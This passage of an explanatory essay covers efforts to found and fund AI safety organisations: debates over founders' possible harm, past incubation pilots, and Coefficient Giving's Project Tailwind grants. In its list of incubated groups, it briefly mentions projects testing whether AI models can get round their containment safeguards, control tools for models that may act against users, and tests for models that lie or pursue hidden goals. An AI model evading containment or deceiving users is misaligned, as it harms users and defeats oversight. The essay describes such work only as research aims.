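Another commenter feared that people who mainly want to build something large would drift towards whatever funders and AI companies like. An AI safety nonprofit has no customers to correct it, so it gets most of its feedback from funders, AI companies and its social circle in the San Francisco Bay Area. The commenter preferred "reluctant founders", researchers who see work that needs doing and build a team because they can't do it alone. Kidd shared some of this concern and said MATS tried to address it by choosing mentors with differing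 views and requiring people to declare conflicts of interest.

### Foundings that may have done harm

The most serious objection concerns *H*, the harm an organisation can do. Habryka saw the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind as the central examples of AI safety founders. All three organisations appear in the field count because they employ safety researchers, but they also build the systems those researchers worry about. Kidd's list of successful foundings leaves them out and consists mostly of research institutes and training programmes. Whether people worried about AI have a good record as founders depends heavily on which list one uses.

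It makes sense for investors to back many risky start-ups and hope that a few succeed, because they can lose only the money they invest. One commenter pointed out that the possible harm in AI safety has no such limit, because an organisation that speeds up dangerous technology can do more damage than several good ones can repair. Kidd thought most AI safety start-ups could do little harm, given how much effort the whole economy already puts into making AI more capable. His exceptions were a new frontier AI company and advocacy that turns people against the cause.

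Habryka expected a less dramatic failure. He thought young people encouraged to start something in AI safety would end up building training environments and selling them to large AI companies. These environments are simulated tasks on which AI models learn by trial and error. Kidd knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and that many more would follow. A third commenter thought environments designed to teach models honesty would do some good, even if their makers knew little about the larger risks.

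Programmes that influence people's careers can also backfire. One commenter had helped MIRI with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020. The clearest change he saw was in a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety, left intending to work on it, and within months took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni did that kind of work at leading AI companies, while 80% worked on AI safety. About 22% of all alumni worked on safety at for-profit companies. Whether that is a good outcome depends on whether such work makes those companies safer or mainly helps them grow.

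Kidd named seven young organisations whose launch he found encouraging, including Goodfire, Transluce and the AI auditing institute AVERI. Habryka was excited about two of the seven, quite negative about one, and neutral or unsure about the other four. He offered Kidd a bet on how they would turn out over five years, with a small panel of trusted outsiders judging the result.

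## Programmes and funders looking for AI safety founders

In 2020, 80,000 Hours mentioned a survey of would-be founders by Jade Leung, who was then running the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project with Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan. They were testing ways to help people start organisations that would benefit the long-term future, including ones working on AI and biological risks. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, which lasted from April 2020 to May 2021.

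### Two early attempts

The survey drew more than 250 replies, but fewer than 25 people had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and work on the long-term future, according to the team's retrospective. In autumn 2020 the team ran a fellowship for ten people, who arrived without a fixed idea and spent about 16 hours a week for ten weeks looking for one. Seven groups emerged, and five applied for seed funding of up to $100,000. Three received offers, but only Josh Jacobson took the money. He got $53,000 for six months to research practical protections such as cleaner air and preparation for nuclear war. The fellowship itself cost about $80,000.

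A second pilot started with 15 ideas, which the team picked from existing lists. The team looked for a respected adviser for each idea and approached 50 possible founders. About a quarter of them applied to lead a project, which suggests that people will take on someone else's idea. But an adviser assessed candidates for only one of the 15 ideas. Some advisers lost enthusiasm once they discussed the details, and other ideas needed months of research before anyone could act on them. Experts mostly told the team that the best idea depended on who was available to carry it out, whereas Charity Entrepreneurship chooses the idea first.

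The project closed mainly because its founders left. One took another job, one went to graduate school, and the third didn't want to carry on alone. The team still thought that somebody should incubate such organisations, but that it should be people who had started organisations themselves. An1lam, a reader, replied that the project had not committed itself to entrepreneurship and had ended up looking like typical effective altruism activities. The fellowship partly supports this criticism, since two days a week for ten weeks is not long to show that a venture can work.

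In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried again, starting from about 300 ideas its staff had collected for reducing existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It published twenty of them, including better information security at AI companies, a database of AI incidents, and help for researchers who want to move from making AI more capable to making it safer. Three researchers spent about 100 hours on the whole exercise, and at most an hour or so on any one idea. They estimated that there was about a 40% chance they would drop a given idea after another five to ten hours' work.

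The team then considered 19 ideas seriously, looked for founders for four of them, and found one team. That team set out to prepare talented students for careers in US policy, with about $65,000 to start. The staff also took on an AI advocacy project themselves. Ben Snodin, who led the work, estimated that it had taken about 2.5 person-years and that five people could launch roughly two projects a year.

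Rethink Priorities then stopped looking for outside founders as its default approach. Funding was scarcer than the team had expected, and funders doubted whether the field needed more projects. The focus on AI also made founders harder to find. They needed to know the field, have contacts in it and care strongly about extreme risks, because a badly run project could do more harm than good. This ruled out many of the experienced entrepreneurs from other fields whom the team had hoped to recruit.

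Snodin also came to doubt his team's method of scoring ideas against weighted criteria, because the researchers had known too little about each project for the scores to add much to their first impressions. He thought they would have learned more from the views of leading people in AI safety. Anyone who copies Charity Entrepreneurship in AI safety would face the same problem, since a researcher comparing an incident database with a security project has little to go on except expert opinion.

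### Catalyze Impact's pilot

Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organisations, lets founders choose their own ideas. For its first programme, in the winter of 2024/25, it wanted people who had a preliminary research plan or were willing to join someone who did. It looked for researchers and engineers who knew AI safety well, and for generalists who could handle finance, hiring and legal work. Participants worked together online in November and December to test possible co-founders. Staff then chose teams for a month in London, where they prepared to raise money. They had access to mentors and a circle of donors, and could ask for a stipend.

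Of the eleven organisations that took part, three were companies and eight were nonprofits or leaned that way. Wiser Human tests whether AI models can get round the safeguards meant to contain them, and Anchor Research studies how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks. The programme interpreted AI safety broadly enough to include Netholabs, a company that records the brains of mice as a step towards emulating whole brains.

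The introductions that Catalyze Impact published at the end describe plans more than results. Seven of the eleven organisations listed only one founder, although the first phase had focused on finding a co-founder. Some had already received money, including Luthien, which builds tools for controlling AI models that may act against their users. But it is unclear how much difference the incubator made. TamperSec, which makes tamper-proof enclosures for AI hardware, had been working full-time since September 2024 with help from several other programmes, and might well have carried on without Catalyze Impact.

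Other organisers have moved much faster. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week programme in San Francisco for people who want to found an AI safety organisation. The organisers decided to launch it about a week ahead, before they had designed it. They received five sign-ups in the first two days, three of them spam, but within days they had 30 participants and were turning strong applicants away. They considered all 30 excellent, but they had very little time to check, and the Longtermist Entrepreneurship team had admitted that it overrated its own fellows.

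### Coefficient Giving starts looking for founders

By late 2025 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had decided that waiting for applications was not enough. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its work on AI governance, wrote that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI had no significant project devoted to them. His examples included AI security, incident reporting, tools to detect dangerous behaviour by AI systems in use, and technology to verify compliance with international treaties on AI. Coefficient Giving and other funders mostly received no promising applications for such work.

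Several of these closely resemble ideas on the 2023 Rethink Priorities list. Publishing that list had not filled the gaps, which suggests that there were more ideas than founders to pursue them.

Muehlhauser wanted much more active grantmaking, in which a funder decides which organisation is missing and offers someone the money to found it. Staff outline the project, look for a suitable founder and try to persuade that person to take it on. They then reshape the plan around the founder's strengths and views, which partly answers the objection that people work badly on other people's ideas. He thought Coefficient's earlier attempts had been very successful but named none of them. The method takes far more staff time than assessing applications, and by May 2026 Coefficient had closed one of its open calls for proposals to make room for it.

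Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to its September 2026 article *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts the 2025 figure at over $400 million, possibly because it includes other AI grants.

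Coefficient said it made the increase because its head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking had come to expect transformative AI sooner, and because the organisation was preparing for a wave of new donations. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies were public. New organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient thinks money they receive now is worth more than money in two years.

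It also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. That is more than twice the $68 million that all of Charity Entrepreneurship's charities had raised by autumn 2025. Irving had been a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, so he is clearly the kind of experienced founder that Neel Nanda and the 2020 advice favoured. His grant is therefore a poor guide to how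 much a first-time founder can expect.

### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving opened its search to the public in September 2026 with Project Tailwind, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. *Project Tailwind* argues that AI needs institutions like aviation's accident investigators and medicine's regulators of clinical trials. Coefficient also pays a bounty for successful referrals, uses talent scouts, and holds pitch days and workshops with other organisations.

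Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding:

| Level | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch and expand an organisation |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | None given | Start something large with exceptional founders, or expand an organisation with a strong record |

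The smallest of these grants equals the maximum for a new Charity Entrepreneurship charity. One seed grant could have funded all ten Catalyze organisations that named a sum, which together wanted at most about $5.8 million. Funders have also become more willing to take risks on unproven teams. In 2021 they preferred to give the Longtermist Entrepreneurship fellows a few months' funding and check on them often. A Tailwind founder can get up to $2 million without any early results, and can ask for more after three months if the work is going well.

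Coefficient invites promising candidates to submit a proposal covering their record, relevant skills and plans. The next step is a short pitch meeting, though especially strong candidates can go straight to it. Staff aim to decide soon after the meeting. They don't expect to answer everyone, and they automatically filter out proposals that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI or that their software identifies as AI-generated.

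Tailwind is mainly for nonprofits. Coefficient will consider public-benefit corporations, which are companies legally committed to a social purpose, but it doesn't expect to fund other companies. Pre-seed applicants don't need a legal entity. Founders can pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries.

Applicants can choose from a published list of ideas or bring their own. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* says that a grantmaker has endorsed each idea and wants to fund it, but that other people may already be working on the problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Luke Muehlhauser on the most important AI safety work nobody is doing*, Muehlhauser describes some of the gaps he sees. He wants organisations that investigate AI incidents and verify companies' safety claims, specialists who test whether models lie or pursue hidden goals, and a group that tracks whether people can still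 follow the models' reasoning.

Max Nadeau, who works on technical AI safety at Coefficient, has a similar list. In *Max Nadeau on recruiting founders for a new wave of AI safety nonprofits* (2026), an interview with 80,000 Hours, he prioritises independent assessment of companies' safety claims, research on aligning far more powerful systems, and shared infrastructure for the field. A convincing proposal explains how the work will reduce catastrophic risk. Good research is not enough, because someone has to use it, for example by changing a decision or adopting a safeguard. A founder who plans to test models for deception should therefore be able to say which company or regulator would act on the results, and why.

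Both interviews are a good guide to what Coefficient Giving wants. They are weaker evidence that founding an organisation is the best choice for a listener, because Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder.

### When Coefficient advises against founding

Coefficient advises people not to start an organisation unless they can give it considerable time over several years. It also warns that some projects belong in an existing organisation, which may already have the expertise, reputation or access to scarce resources that the work needs. It strongly recommends talking to anyone who might already be doing the work. Founders can use a pre-seed grant to have these conversations, and if they decide the project belongs in an existing organisation, they can ask Coefficient to fund a new team there.

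This is close to the 2020 advice from 80,000 Hours, except that Coefficient will pay people to check whether a gap is real, while 80,000 Hours told them to take a job in the field first. Checking is worthwhile because, even after a fairly thorough search, Snodin's team found at least one area much more crowded than it had expected. The team also kept finding ideas, such as new research agendas, that needed an existing group rather than a new organisation. For example, Julian Hazell, a Coefficient grantmaker, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, also run a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

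The advice to Tailwind applicants does not mention the harm that a bad organisation can do to its field, which was central to the 2020 warning. Coefficient's grantmakers may well consider this harm when they judge a proposal, but founders have to think of it for themselves.

Coefficient particularly wants to hear from staff at leading AI companies, many of whom it thinks could do more good by starting their own projects. When a founder comes from a company's safety team, the company loses some of its ability to make its own models safer. The world may lose little when an engineer stops making models more capable, and people who think that work is dangerous would consider it a gain.

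### Too few people to judge the proposals

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without the hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

One reader, who had sometimes served as a temporary grantmaker for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five established organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want money from other sources, and that others could use more but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Some were also waiting for a review that staff had no time to do.

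That last reason complicates the case for new organisations, because a new nonprofit can take a grantmaker's attention from an old one even when money is plentiful. Active grantmaking takes more attention per dollar than renewing a grant, so recruiting a founder through months of searching may delay the expansion of a group that already works well. Even so, grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, both established groups.

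A shortage of staff also favours large grants, since checking a $20 million proposal is unlikely to take a hundred times as long as checking one for $200,000. That helps founders with long track records and big plans and may leave less time for unknown applicants whose ideas need a small trial.

Even careful grantmakers have little firm evidence. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, discussions with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Coefficient tells applicants that its goal, avoiding a catastrophe, is "nearly impossible to measure". In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Austin agrees with 80,000 Hours that many companies get better feedback than research nonprofits because they need revenue. Revenue is an imperfect test, though, because customers may pay most for work that does little to reduce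 catastrophic risk.

Funding for AI safety may also not last. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's main donors have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could reduce several sources of funding at once. A founder who had hired fifty people on a two-year grant would then have trouble finding another donor to keep paying them.
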